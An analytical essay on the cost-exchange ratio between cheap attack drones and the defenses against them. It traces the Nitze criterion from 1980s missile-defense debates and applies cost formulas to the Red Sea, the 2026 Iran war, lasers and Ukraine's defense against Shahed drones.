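# The cost exchange between cheap drones and the defenses against them

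## How to measure the cost exchange between attack and defense

The usual measure of the cost exchange between attack and defense is the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to stop one more attacking weapon divided by what the attacker spends to add it. If the ratio is above 1, each added weapon costs the defender more than the attacker. For example, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimates that the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that flies to its target and explodes there, costs roughly $35,000. The PAC-3 MSE, a missile that the American Patriot air defense system fires, costs about $4 million, according to an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point by Peter Mitchell, a US Army officer and air defense expert. A defender who stops the drone with one such missile spends about 114 times what the attacker spent.

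The Shahed is a one-way attack drone, and Russia builds its own version, the Geran-2. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is much smaller but can destroy armored vehicles and bunkers. A pilot steers it using video from its camera, mostly near the front line. *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a July 2026 study by the US Congressional Budget Office, reports that some FPV drones trail a thin fiber-optic cable back to the pilot, so they give off no radio signal for a defender to detect or jam.

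An interceptor is anything a defender fires to destroy an incoming weapon. Interceptor missiles like the PAC-3 MSE are expensive largely because engineers designed them to shoot down ballistic missiles and aircraft. An interceptor drone is a cheap, fast drone that destroys another drone in flight, often by ramming it. Some models can circle over the defended area and switch targets after launch.

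### The Nitze criterion

This measure was applied to missile defense before it was applied to drones. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on defenses against Soviet nuclear missiles. On February 20, 1985, his arms control adviser Paul Nitze gave a speech in Philadelphia titled "On the Road to a More Stable Peace", as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records. Nitze said any such defense had to work, survive an attack on itself, and be "cost effective at the margin".

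The text, which appears in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), takes the first test as given and explains the other two. A fragile defense would tempt the enemy to strike it first. Adding defense also had to cost less than adding offense, because otherwise the Soviet Union would have a reason to build more missiles. People now call this third test the Nitze criterion.

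"At the margin" matters because the attacker is deciding whether to add one more weapon. Suppose a defense costs $50 billion to set up and $1 million for each further interceptor, each of which reliably stops one warhead, and suppose a warhead costs $5 million. Once the defense is set up, an attacker who adds a warhead spends $5 million to make the defender spend $1 million. The attacker loses that exchange even though the defense, with its setup cost averaged over a few hundred warheads, costs far more than $5 million per warhead.

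The reverse also happens. A defender may already own a large, fully paid-for system and still lose on every additional shot.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, also defined the ratio by increments. It cautioned that a good ratio does not help a country that cannot afford the base system, and that the ratio a defender needs depends on how far the other side will go to outspend the defender.

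People argued bitterly over whether SDI could pass this cost test. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* (1985) argued that it could, mainly because cheaper electronics would help defense more than offense. The price of a basic computing element had fallen from about $10 in the late 1950s to two thousandths of a cent. Missile defense needed enormous amounts of computing to tell warheads from decoys, while offensive missiles had already gained nearly all the accuracy that better electronics could give them. The paper also argued that Soviet countermeasures would be costly. A faster-burning rocket would give the defense less time to hit it but would carry more fuel and fewer warheads, so Moscow would need more rockets.

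The same paper cites a Soviet source who put the cost of effective countermeasures at 1 to 2 percent of the cost of the defense.

Heritage showed that components were getting cheaper, but neither it nor anyone else could show what it would cost to intercept one more warhead. The Office of Technology Assessment put the burden of proof on those who expected a favorable cost-exchange ratio. It thought it possible but not very likely that defensive technology would outpace offensive weapons and countermeasures.

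The criterion also had opponents inside the administration. *SDI Briefing*, a January 1987 memorandum by Tobey and Steiner of the National Security Council staff, reported that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger feared the criterion would block any first deployment, because a first deployment has fixed costs that do not fit a comparison of one interceptor with one warhead. The plan under discussion called for 210 satellites with ten interceptors each and up to 1,000 more interceptors on the ground, for $32 billion to $60 billion. That averages $10 million to $19 million per interceptor, but the average includes the cost of tracking satellites, and adding one more interceptor would not require more of them.

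Weinberger had a point about averages, but it supports measuring at the margin. The two staff members called his concern legitimate but still wanted to keep the criterion for political reasons. They also advised avoiding "a simple comparison of U.S. interceptor vs. Soviet warhead costs", which does not suggest much confidence in the result.

They could rely on existing policy. The White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), the directive that set the program's public position, described the test as more than economic. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive 261* (February 1987) then defined the test by incentives, under which a defense should give an adversary no reason to acquire or keep extra offensive forces. It also stated that SDI had not yet produced an advanced defense that met the criteria.

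Daniel Graham, a retired general who campaigned for missile defense, believed that Nitze's tests were meant to kill SDI. General William Burns, who had served on Nitze's negotiating team, replied that they would kill only an early and imprudent deployment. Both remarks appear in *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*. In Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (2010), Michael Krepon argued that the ambitious defenses could not pass the tests, which were so sensible that supporters of those defenses could hardly object to them.

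One argument from the 1987 directive does not apply to drones. The directive held that a partial defense could still deter a nuclear first strike because the attacker could not know which warheads would get through, and adding warheads would not remove that uncertainty. This matters to a planner who must destroy particular missile silos in one strike, but someone who sends drones at a country's power grid every night for a year can mostly plan around the average number that get through.

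### Three formulas

Against drones, the ratio takes this form:

cost-exchange ratio = interceptors fired per drone × interceptor price ÷ drone price

A defender who fires two $4 million missiles at a $35,000 drone spends $8 million, a cost ratio of about 229 to 1. With $2,500 interceptor drones that succeed 60 percent of the time, the defender needs 1.67 interceptors on average to bring down one attacking drone, at a cost of about $4,170. The ratio is then 0.12 to 1, which means the attacker spends over eight times as much as the defender.

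The ratio alone cannot tell anyone whether the defense is any good. For that one needs leakage, the share of attacking weapons that get through:

attacker's cost per hit = drone price ÷ leakage

A hit costs the attacker $350,000 if one drone in ten gets through, and $700,000 if one in twenty does. The number of tries the defender gets makes a large difference here. The figures below are for the same $2,500 interceptor and assume that each try is independent and that the defender stops after a success.

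| Tries available | Leakage | Attacker's cost per hit | Defender's average spending per incoming drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $87,500 | $2,500 |
| 2 | 16% | $218,750 | $3,500 |
| 3 | 6.4% | about $547,000 | $3,900 |

The cost per kill is $4,170 in every row, so the cost-exchange ratio per kill stays at 0.12. But the attacker pays six times as much for a hit in the last row as in the first. A defense can have an excellent ratio and still let many weapons through, particularly at saturation, when more weapons arrive than it can engage in the time it has.

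Neither formula tells a commander whether to shoot at the drone now on the radar. That depends on a third comparison:

firing pays when the price of the shot is less than the expected damage it prevents

Expected damage is the loss from a hit multiplied by the chance of a hit. A defensive shot breaks even when the expected damage it prevents equals its price. The $2,500 interceptor drone, which works about six times in ten, breaks even when an attacking drone threatens about $4,170 of expected damage, and an attack on almost anything worth defending threatens at least that much. A $4 million missile that works nine times in ten breaks even at about $4.4 million.

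A second missile fired at the same moment helps only if the first one misses, which happens one time in ten. On average it prevents 9 percent of the damage, so it is worth its price only when at least about $44 million is at stake. Firing two missiles may therefore be justified to protect a warship but not a fuel truck.

Some losses from drone attacks, such as deaths, have no agreed price. An Iranian drone strike killed six American service members at a command center in Kuwait in March 2026, according to the Small Wars Journal's *CBO* (2026).

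A defender can also reduce the damage that attacks do. The Mitchell Institute (2026), an airpower research group, recommends backing every active defense against small drones with hardened shelters, dispersal, netting and decoys. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a light protective structure, of the kind that could cover a hangar, costs less than $400,000, a tenth of the price of one PAC-3 MSE interceptor. Cost-exchange ratios leave out such structures because they don't shoot anything down.

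### What the price of a shot leaves out

Decoys are the easiest way to shift the cost ratio against the defender. Suppose the attacker can build an unarmed drone for $5,000 that looks on radar like the $35,000 one. If the defender fires two Patriot missiles at the decoy, the ratio is 1,600 to 1. Even with an interceptor drone, the ratio is 0.83 to 1, so the defender spends only slightly less than the attacker.

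The remedy is to distinguish real threats from decoys more reliably, which requires better sensors, and the formula leaves out their cost. The Office of Technology Assessment had already named sorting warheads from decoys as one of the hardest problems for SDI.

A July 2026 estimate from the Congressional Budget Office gives some idea of the remaining costs. Its model base is a square five miles on a side. The fullest defense in the estimate has four radars, twelve systems that detect and jam radio links, four interceptor systems, sixteen handheld jammers and a command system to connect them. Buying and installing all this costs about $74 million, and supporting it costs $5 million a year. For 100 bases, the total is $7.4 billion, plus $500 million a year. Smaller defenses cost less, down to about $1 million for a base with only the handheld jammers.

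Those totals leave out two costs. The Budget Office assumed that existing troops would run the equipment. If the Army had to add a company of 66 soldiers at each base, it would spend another $6.6 million a year per base, which is more than the cost of support. The equipment may also need replacing every four or five years as drones change. If the $74 million is spread over five years, and support and the extra soldiers are included, defending one base costs about $26 million a year even without an attack.

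The price of a shot is a poor measure of what a defense costs. An annual cost of about $26 million works out to $2.6 million per drone if ten drones come in a year, and about $26,000 per drone if a thousand come. Even the lower figure is several times the $4,170 that the interceptor drones cost per kill.

The study covers only drones less than 10 feet long and under 600 pounds. It does not compare the price of a drone with the price of stopping it, so it cannot yield a cost-exchange ratio. It does show an asymmetry that the ratio leaves out. Every base needs its own equipment, because a radar in one state cannot protect a base in another, so the defender's costs rise linearly with the number of bases. The attacker, however, can send every drone to a single base. For the defender, "one more unit" may mean another interceptor if the attacker adds drones, or another $74 million base if the attacker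 adds targets.

### Whether to fire, and who runs out first

In a Modern War Institute essay, Peter Mitchell objects to how far people take the comparison between the price of an interceptor and the price of its target. He accepts that firing a PAC-3 at a $500 drone is unsustainable, and he wants cheap interceptors and lasers quickly. But he worries that people will apply the same reasoning to the systems that stop ballistic missiles, which have no cheap substitute. He argues that an interceptor's cost should be compared with the loss it prevents. Iran launched two hundred ballistic missiles at Israel in October 2024, and if 10 percent had got through, twenty 750-kilogram warheads would have hit crowded cities.

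He also argues that long-range air defense keeps enemy bombers away, and that exchange ratios don't count the attacks this prevents. He cites a Ukrainian Patriot crew that shot down a Russian A-50 radar aircraft some 150 kilometers behind the front. The aircraft was worth about $350 million, more than the price of eighty PAC-3 MSE interceptors.

Mitchell is right about the decision to fire, and the third formula, which leaves out the price of the drone, expresses his argument. He compares the cost of the missile with that of a $2.5 billion destroyer, which overstates the case a little because one drone is unlikely to sink a destroyer. But two missiles, costing $8 million together, are worth firing if they reduce the chance of losing the ship by just 0.32 percentage points, even without counting the crew.

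The cost exchange does matter in a long contest, where the question is who runs out first. For example, a defender might have 600 missiles in stock and receive 50 more each month. If the attacker sends 100 drones a month and the defender fires two missiles at each, the stock falls by 150 a month and is gone in four months. By then the attacker has spent $14 million on drones and the defender has fired $3.2 billion worth of missiles, even though each shot may have been the right decision at the time.

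The missiles would also have run out in the same month if they had been free, because the timing depended on the rate of production and the number of missiles fired at each drone. Price matters here mostly because expensive weapons tend to be slow to build and few in number.

If both sides can expand production, the outcome depends on their budgets instead. The defender can keep up as long as the ratio of its budget to the attacker's is larger than the cost-exchange ratio. This condition quantifies the Office of Technology Assessment's caution about willingness to outspend. At 3 to 1, a rich country can hold off a poor one indefinitely. At 229 to 1, almost no country can keep up. At 0.12 to 1, the defender falls behind only if the attacker's budget is more than eight times its own.

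Mitchell's point about deterrence is also a reason not to fire freely. If a loaded Patriot launcher keeps bombers away, a missile fired at a Shahed costs more than $4 million, because it is no longer available against bombers. The cost of a shot should include the value of other uses the defender may soon have for the missile. Israel seems to have reasoned this way in October 2024, when, by Mitchell's own account, it saved interceptors by letting through some of the missiles it judged less destructive.

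## Missiles and lasers against drones in the Red Sea, Israel and the Gulf

### The Red Sea, 2023 to 2025

In November 2023 the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls part of Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles. For eighteen months, the US Navy had to decide how freely to fire at these weapons. American ships and aircraft had shot down about 480 Houthi drones by January 2025, according to *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Only 18 percent of the Houthi attacks did any damage, mostly to merchant ships, and none damaged an American warship.

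The Navy fired 120 SM-2 and 80 SM-6 long-range air defense missiles, 20 shorter-range ESSMs, and 20 SM-3s, which are designed to hit ballistic missiles. Together they cost more than $1 billion. Navy Secretary John Phelan called the remaining stocks "dangerously low".

Dividing $1 billion by 480 drones gives a bad estimate of the cost of destroying each one, about $2.1 million, or 60 times the price of a $35,000 Shahed. The Navy fired many of the missiles at ballistic and cruise missiles, and aircraft shot down some of the drones. Even if each of the 240 missiles had destroyed a drone, they would account for only half of the 480, and the Navy usually fires about two missiles per target.

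One passage by the destroyer USS Stockdale involved all of these. The Houthis launched four ballistic missiles at the ship. It shot down three and ignored the fourth, which had gone off course. Eleven minutes later the ship's radar picked up what was probably a cruise missile, and F-35 fighters from a carrier more than 500 miles away destroyed it. Within a few hours Air Force F-16s were shooting down a second salvo, mainly drones and cruise missiles.

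So the true ratio varied widely from one drone to the next. The 240 missiles cost a little over $4 million each on average, so if two were fired at one drone, stopping it cost about $8 million, over 200 times the drone's price. Shooting down a drone with one laser-guided rocket from an F-16 cost less than $40,000 plus the cost of the flight, a ratio of about 1 if the flight is left out.

### Which weapon to fire first

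A destroyer carries long-range missiles, shorter-range missiles, a 5-inch gun and a rapid-fire 20-millimeter gun. The Navy fires the longest-range weapon first and works down the list if it misses. Fred Pyle, a retired admiral who directed the Navy's surface warfare division, said the aim of engaging early is "to give yourself decision space". But the commander of the USS Carney said that many engagements lasted only 9 to 20 seconds, and at least one cruise missile came within a mile of a destroyer before the 20-millimeter gun stopped it.

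Navy leaders and Peter Mitchell both object that the cost exchange is secondary when ships and sailors are at risk. They are right that protecting a ship is worth the price of a missile, but the case for firing the expensive missile first depends on how good the ship's other defenses are.

If a ship's guns and short-range missiles stop 90 percent of the drones that reach them, first firing a $4 million missile that works nine times in ten cuts the chance of a hit from 10 percent to 1 percent. That is worth the money if a hit would cost at least about $44 million, so the captain's decision is easy. If the guns and short-range missiles stop 99 percent, the same $4 million missile cuts the chance only from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. A hit would then have to cost about $444 million to justify firing it, which makes the decision hard.

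Destroyers cannot quickly or easily reload their missile tubes at sea. Pettyjohn and Campbell believe the Houthis were trying to exhaust the Navy's missiles so that an attack would eventually succeed. They suggest that the Navy consider saving its scarcest missiles for the hardest targets and using cheaper, shorter-range weapons against drones. Ships would then get fewer shots at each drone, so this makes sense only if the cheaper weapons are reliable.

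An enlisted sailor on the USS Mason improvised by trying the ship's 5-inch gun against drones. A destroyer carries 600 shells for the gun and can fire 16 to 20 a minute, enough for at least half an hour of continuous fire. The Navy has since invested in guidance kits for the shells and in fuses that set them off near a target.

The Air Force turned to the Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System, a kit that adds laser guidance to an ordinary 70-millimeter rocket. The guided rocket costs less than $40,000, while an air-to-air missile can cost up to $1 million. But a fighter carrying these rockets has less room for the missiles it would need against enemy fighters.

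The United States also attacked the drones before launch. In January 2024, it and Britain began striking Houthi weapons in Yemen, and in March 2025 the United States started a seven-week bombing campaign that hit more than 1,000 targets. Within a month, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reported 55 percent fewer drone attacks and 69 percent fewer ballistic missile launches. The Houthis agreed to a ceasefire on May 6. The bombing probably helped, although attacks on ships had peaked in June 2024 and dropped steeply well before the campaign began.

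The cost-exchange ratio leaves out these strikes, and how much they save depends on how expensive the defense is. If defenders would have fired two $4 million missiles at each drone, destroying ten drones in a warehouse saves $80 million in interceptors. It saves only about $42,000 if $2,500 interceptor drones could have stopped them, which is a small fraction of the cost of an air raid. Houthi air defenses added to the cost of the strikes by shooting down at least a dozen Reaper surveillance drones over Yemen.

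### The Gulf and Israel in 2026

The war with Iran was far larger. The United States and Israel attacked on February 28, 2026, and Iran fired back at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. A ceasefire began on April 8, but heavy fighting resumed in July.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, gave Congress the broadest count of the first phase. Cooper (2026) reported in *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services* that American and partner defenses had shot down more than 1,500 ballistic missiles and 6,000 one-way attack drones, including weapons aimed at Israel.

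In June the head of the Gulf Cooperation Council said that its members had intercepted over 7,000 missiles and drones (Gulf Times, *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones*, 2026). In November he told the UN Security Council that Iran had *fired* over 7,000 at them (Kossaify, *Iran fired over 7,000 missiles and drones at Gulf nations*, 2026). Both statements can be true, but together they don't give a useful estimate of how many got through.

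The United Arab Emirates published better numbers at first. By March 8 it had detected 1,422 drones and intercepted 1,342, or 94 percent, according to Breaking Defense (2026), which also noted that the government then began to release less. At $35,000 a drone, Iran spent about $620,000 for each of the 80 that got through. Some of those probably hit nothing of value, so a damaging hit cost more.

The UAE had faced 2,256 drones and 563 missiles by the April ceasefire, according to Long War Journal's *Iran's war against regional states* (2026). Drone attacks fell from roughly 158 a day in the first nine days to about 27 a day afterward. American officials pointed to falling launch counts as a sign of success, but Kelly Grieco, an airpower expert at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the share of Iranian weapons reaching their targets had meanwhile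 risen.

Grieco also produced the most quoted estimate of the cost exchange. Semafor reported her calculation, made after the first weekend, that the UAE had spent roughly $20 to $28 shooting down drones for every dollar Iran spent on them. In a post on X quoted by Middle East Eye, she put the cost of a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000. According to a news article reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, she assumed about 500 interceptions at $500,000 to $1.5 million each.

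Those inputs allow a much wider range than $20 to $28. Stopping a $50,000 drone for $500,000 is a ratio of 10, and stopping a $20,000 drone for $1.5 million is a ratio of 75. Pairing the two low figures gives 25 and pairing the two high ones gives 30, close to the range Grieco published. She later told the Financial Times that the ratio was at least 10 to 1 when the UAE used medium-range missiles, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. "At least 10" is safer to use because the narrower range depends on how the prices are paired.

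People also sometimes cite her drone ratio alongside her estimate that Iran spent $177 million to $360 million attacking the UAE that weekend. Nearly all of that money went on ballistic missiles, which cost $1 million to $2 million each. Five hundred Shaheds would have cost $25 million at most.

Iran's drone campaign was partly meant to make the Gulf states spend these sums. *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that in the first week the drones did more to disrupt infrastructure and use up defenders' expensive interceptors than to cause direct military damage.

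The weapons that got through still did serious harm. Iran hit radars, satellite communications and aircraft at American bases in five Gulf states, as Scanlon (2026), in *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower*, reported. One strike destroyed an E-3, a large radar plane, in Saudi Arabia. The American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, put the damage to American bases at more than $5 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Iranian F-5 Jet Breached US Air Defences*. For comparison, at $35,000 a drone and Grieco's prices for missiles, the weapons that Cooper's forces and their partners intercepted had cost Iran something like $1.7 billion to $3.2 billion. An attack can lose most of its weapons and still do more damage than it cost. (Iran lost far more than that to American and Israeli bombing, of course.)

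### Patriot production and stocks

American forces fired 1,060 to 1,430 of their roughly 2,330 Patriot interceptors in 39 days, according to CSIS estimates in *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026). Lockheed Martin, which makes the newest Patriot missile, built about 600 of them in 2025. The United States therefore used Patriots 17 to 22 times as fast as Lockheed Martin made the newest model. Replacing them would take about two years at the 2025 rate, even if the United States received every missile built.

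Ukraine urgently wants Patriots to defend against Russian ballistic missiles, and some European governments are holding on to theirs, according to Reuters' *What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026).

Israel also relied on American interceptors. US officials told The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the United States had fired more than 200 THAAD interceptors in Israel's defense, about half its stock. THAAD is a ground-based system that hits ballistic missiles at higher altitudes than Patriot does. American ships fired over 100 more interceptors. Israel fired fewer than 100 Arrow missiles and around 90 David's Sling missiles. A cost ratio based only on Israel's spending would therefore greatly understate the cost of defending Israel.

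By late July the United States had 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors left, about a third of the prewar stock, according to CSIS estimates in Stars and Stripes (2026). It had 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors. These are outside estimates, and they vary between reports. CSIS put the prewar THAAD stock at about 360 in one report and 452 in a later one.

Perhaps not much of this was due to drones. At two shots each, 1,500 ballistic missiles would take 3,000 interceptors, more than all the Patriots and THAADs that American forces fired. Gulf states did fire Patriots at Shaheds, which was wasteful whenever a cheaper weapon could have done the job. But cheap drone defenses can save only the interceptors that would otherwise be fired at drones. For ballistic missiles there are "no good alternatives to Patriot and THAAD", according to two CSIS analysts in a report quoted by Army Times (2026).

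The Army responded in July by awarding Lockheed Martin a production contract worth up to $58.6 billion. New factories take years to increase supply. In November, *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026), another CSIS assessment, still described a few munitions as "critically short" while President Trump considered resuming the war.

### What the defenders changed

The cheapest change was better coordination. Cooper's command put American air defenders inside partner countries' Patriot units and opened a shared operations center in Qatar, partly to align the countries' firing rules. That should help keep two batteries from firing missiles at the same target. Gulf states and the Pentagon also sought Ukrainian interceptor drones.

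American forces again attacked the drones at their source, with roughly 800 strikes on Iranian drone-launching units and storage sites and more than 1,450 on weapons factories. They also used their own one-way attack drones in combat for the first time. The drone, called LUCAS, costs about $35,000, the same as a Shahed, according to Oman Observer's *The cheap drones shaping the war with Iran*.

These attack drones are behind Cooper's best-known claim. He told senators on May 14 that "we have flipped the cost curve in many ways", according to the Washington Examiner's *US has ‘flipped the cost curve’ in countering Iranian drones* (2026). His first reason was that Iran's newer drones are jet-powered and carry better sensors, so defenders were no longer firing expensive missiles at $35,000 drones. His second was that cheap American drones were forcing Iran to defend itself with more expensive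 weapons.

Neither reason shows that stopping a drone had become cheap. If Iran switches to a drone that costs, say, $200,000, two Patriots still cost $8 million, and the ratio falls from 229 to 40 only because the attacker is paying more. The second reason concerns American attacks, in which Iran is the defender. That is an advantage for the United States, but it doesn't make protecting a base in Kuwait any cheaper.

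The July fighting also counts against him. A US official told Turse (2026), in *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses*, that Iran had attacked at least nine American outposts after July 9 and that several had suffered significant damage. The official said Iran had overwhelmed the defenses by mixing drones with advanced ballistic missiles. Interceptors were so scarce that American forces were letting some weapons through when they judged no American lives were in danger. This is a sensible way to ration missiles, and Israel did something similar in 2024, but a defender who had solved the cost problem would not need to ration them.

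### Lasers

People hope lasers will solve this problem because a laser has no missiles to run out of. It holds an intense beam on one spot of the drone until the heat burns through the skin, ignites the fuel or weakens a wing enough to break it. The time this takes is called dwell time. A weaker beam can blind the drone's camera.

Pettyjohn and Campbell wrote in 2025 that high-energy lasers did not seem mature enough to field at scale. A laser has to target drones one at a time, while high-power microwaves can disable several at once. Lasers also need a lot of power, and the atmosphere easily disrupts the beam.

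Together, these limits cap the number of drones a laser can destroy in one attack, however little each shot costs. Suppose a laser can reach 5 kilometers, needs 5 seconds of dwell time and takes 2 seconds to aim again. A drone flying at 50 meters a second is in range for 100 seconds, so the laser can destroy about 14 drones that arrive together before the rest get through. If haze halves the range and doubles the dwell time, it can destroy four. Against jet-powered drones flying twice as fast, it can destroy seven on a clear day and two in haze.

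Laser shots are cheap. If a third of the electricity ends up in the beam, a 100-kilowatt laser firing for 5 seconds uses about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, which costs around ten cents. Officials' figures are higher but still very low. In 2022 Naftali Bennett, then Israel's prime minister, put the cost of a shot from Iron Beam, a laser developed by the Israeli company Rafael, at $3.50. Britain's Ministry of Defence estimates about £10 per shot for DragonFire, which the missile maker MBDA is developing with partners.

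The laser systems are expensive. Israel signed a deal worth about $500 million in October 2024 to expand Iron Beam production, and its military received the first operational system in December 2025. Britain awarded MBDA a £316 million contract in November 2025 and planned to put DragonFire on a destroyer by 2027. Calculating a price per laser would require knowing how many lasers each contract buys.

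Most of the evidence that lasers work comes from their buyers and sellers. Israel's defense ministry and Rafael said in 2025 that soldiers had used lower-power prototypes to shoot down scores of incoming threats during the war that began in October 2023, but did not say how many attempts failed. DragonFire shot down fast drones in British trials, but the trials did not include an attack meant to overwhelm it.

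The full cost of a laser kill is:

cost per kill = system price ÷ lifetime kills + energy per kill

The table uses an illustrative price of $50 million and $10 of energy per kill. It leaves out crews, maintenance and radar.

| Lifetime kills | Cost per kill | Comparable cost |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about $7.1 million | two Patriot missiles, $8 million |
| 500 | about $100,000 | three Shaheds, $105,000 |
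| 1,250 | about $40,000 | one laser-guided rocket |
| 5,000 | about $10,000 | four interceptor drones |
| 12,000 | about $4,200 | one kill by interceptor drones |

A laser's cost per kill falls below a Patriot's almost immediately, but the laser needs about 12,000 kills to match interceptor drones. Few lasers would face that many drones. If ten lasers had protected the UAE and destroyed all 2,256 drones that Iran sent before the April ceasefire, each would have averaged about 226 kills, at roughly $221,000 per kill. Ten short-range lasers could not cover the whole country, and adding more would raise the cost per kill.

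Lasers look much better at the margin, which is where the Nitze criterion applies. Once a laser is in place, stopping one more $35,000 drone costs the defender about $10. But if drones arrive faster than the laser can burn through them, stopping more at once requires another $50 million laser.

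## Ukraine's defense against Shahed drones, and the economics of FPV drones

### What a hit costs Russia

Russia launched more than 73,870 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine between February 2022 and early 2026, according to Terzi and Khomovska's history of Ukraine's air defense for the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research center. Ukraine's air force publishes how many drones Russia launches and how many Ukraine stops, so outsiders can estimate what each hit costs Russia.

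CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* covers September 2022 through December 2024, when Russia launched more than 14,700 one-way attack drones. About 90 percent of the Shaheds failed to reach their targets. An Israeli missile expert put the price of a Shahed as low as $20,000 to $30,000, Forbes Ukraine used $50,000, and a British analyst who had inspected the parts of a captured drone said about $80,000. CSIS chose $35,000, halfway between $20,000 and $50,000, partly because Russia had begun building simpler drones at home, including one the Ukrainians shot down whose engine had no starter.

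Shahed drones cost $35,000 each and one in ten hits its target, so Russia pays $350,000 per target struck. The cheapest missile by this measure is probably the Kh-22 cruise missile, which costs around $1 million per target struck even though almost 95 percent of Kh-22s get through.

This result depends heavily on the price of the drone. If a Shahed costs $80,000, a hit costs $800,000, which is not much less than a hit with the missile. The Kh-22 also carries about 20 times the payload, so Russia pays roughly $450 per pound delivered by missile and $3,200 per pound delivered by drone. A missile may therefore be the cheaper way to destroy a factory, even though the Shahed is a cheap way to hit an electrical substation.

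The data also count decoys as Shaheds. If 40 percent of the launches were $5,000 decoys, a hit cost Russia only $230,000. The data don't include what Ukraine fired, so the researchers could not calculate a cost-exchange ratio.

Shaheds became much more effective in 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, tracks launches and hits each month. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) separates armed drones from decoys. The last column below uses the $35,000 price for armed drones and $5,000 for decoys. The hit rate assumes that armed drones scored all the hits.

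| Month in 2025 | All launches | Armed drones | Hits | Hits per armed drone | Russia's cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2,629 | about 1,550 | 90 | 6% | $663,000 |
| July | 6,297 | about 3,700 | 723 | 19% | $198,000 |
| October | 5,298 | 3,063 | 989 | 32% | $120,000 |
| December | 5,131 | 3,065 | 886 | 29% | $133,000 |

Anokhin gives three reasons for the rise. Russia struck more often near the front line and the border, where flights are short. New antennas resisted Ukrainian jamming, and cameras with radio links let operators steer around defenses.

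The largest raids had some of the lowest hit rates, the opposite of what saturation would seem to produce. On December 26–27, Russia launched 519 drones and fewer than 5 percent hit anything, while attacks with 100 to 200 drones sometimes had hit rates of 40 to 50 percent. However, the large raids went deep into Ukraine alongside missiles, and Anokhin thinks the drones were mainly meant to exhaust the defenses so that the missiles got through. The cost per drone hit doesn't account for this.

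In the spring of 2026 the trend reversed. Presidential adviser Oleksandr Kamyshin said in late May that Ukraine could intercept up to 97 percent of Shaheds, according to *Шахед*, an article by Ведмеденко (2026) for the news agency UNIAN. The article also cites an estimate that a Russian-built Shahed costs at least $50,000, and argues that Russia's upgrades are raising the price. If only 3 percent of $50,000 drones get through, each hit costs about $1.7 million, and the Kh-22 missile is cheaper. The 97 percent figure probably reflects a very good week, though, since the official rates for October and late November were closer to 90 percent.

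### Cheap weapons first, missiles last

Ukraine improved its defense by using many cheap weapons and saving its missiles for targets that nothing else can stop.

The first problem is finding the drones. Ground radars cannot detect a low-flying drone beyond the horizon, and Ukraine has too few to cover the country. It fills the gaps with cameras, infrared sensors, reports from civilians who see or hear the drones, and microphones that pick up the Shahed's moped-like engine noise from several kilometers away. Software combines all this into one picture that crews can view on a tablet.

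Crews then try the cheap methods. Jammers cut a drone off from satellite navigation or feed it false positions so that it flies off course. Trucks with heavy machine guns wait along the likely routes. Interceptor drones chase whatever gets past these defenses, and crews use missiles last. Terzi and Khomovska call air defense "an economic duel", in which the defender must match each threat with a suitably cheap weapon. They also argue that the number of targets a defense can handle in a short time matters more than its total kills.

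Even a few missile shots can make the defense cost more than the drones it stops. Suppose the cheap methods cost $5,000 per drone stopped, on average, and a missile kill costs $1 million, about what CSIS gives for a missile from NASAMS, a Western air defense system. Against a $35,000 drone, the cost-exchange ratio reaches 1 when missiles make 3 percent of the kills. If they make 10 percent, the ratio is 3. Ukraine therefore gains more from a cheap weapon that replaces its last few missile shots than from making its machine guns even cheaper.

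### How good are interceptor drones?

Interceptor drones were the fastest-growing part of this defense. Most of the figures come from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in reporting favorable ones.

Ukraine built 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), which puts their "mission success rate" above 60 percent. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Interceptor Drones Now Account for 30% of Air Defense Kills* reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky gave an average of 68 percent. It lists the drones' prices as $3,000 to $5,000. The figure in its title comes from Yuriy Cherevashenko, an air force deputy commander, who said in February 2026 that interceptor drones made 30 percent of all kills of airborne targets.

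Each interceptor costs $4,000 and succeeds 60 to 68 percent of the time, so shooting down one Shahed costs $5,900 to $6,700 on average. A Shahed costs $50,000, so the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's is about 0.12 to 0.13.

Neither the council nor Zelensky defined success. If the rate counts only interceptors whose pilots found the target, it leaves out launches that failed because of a fault, a lost signal or a bad radar track, and the true cost per kill is higher than the rate suggests.

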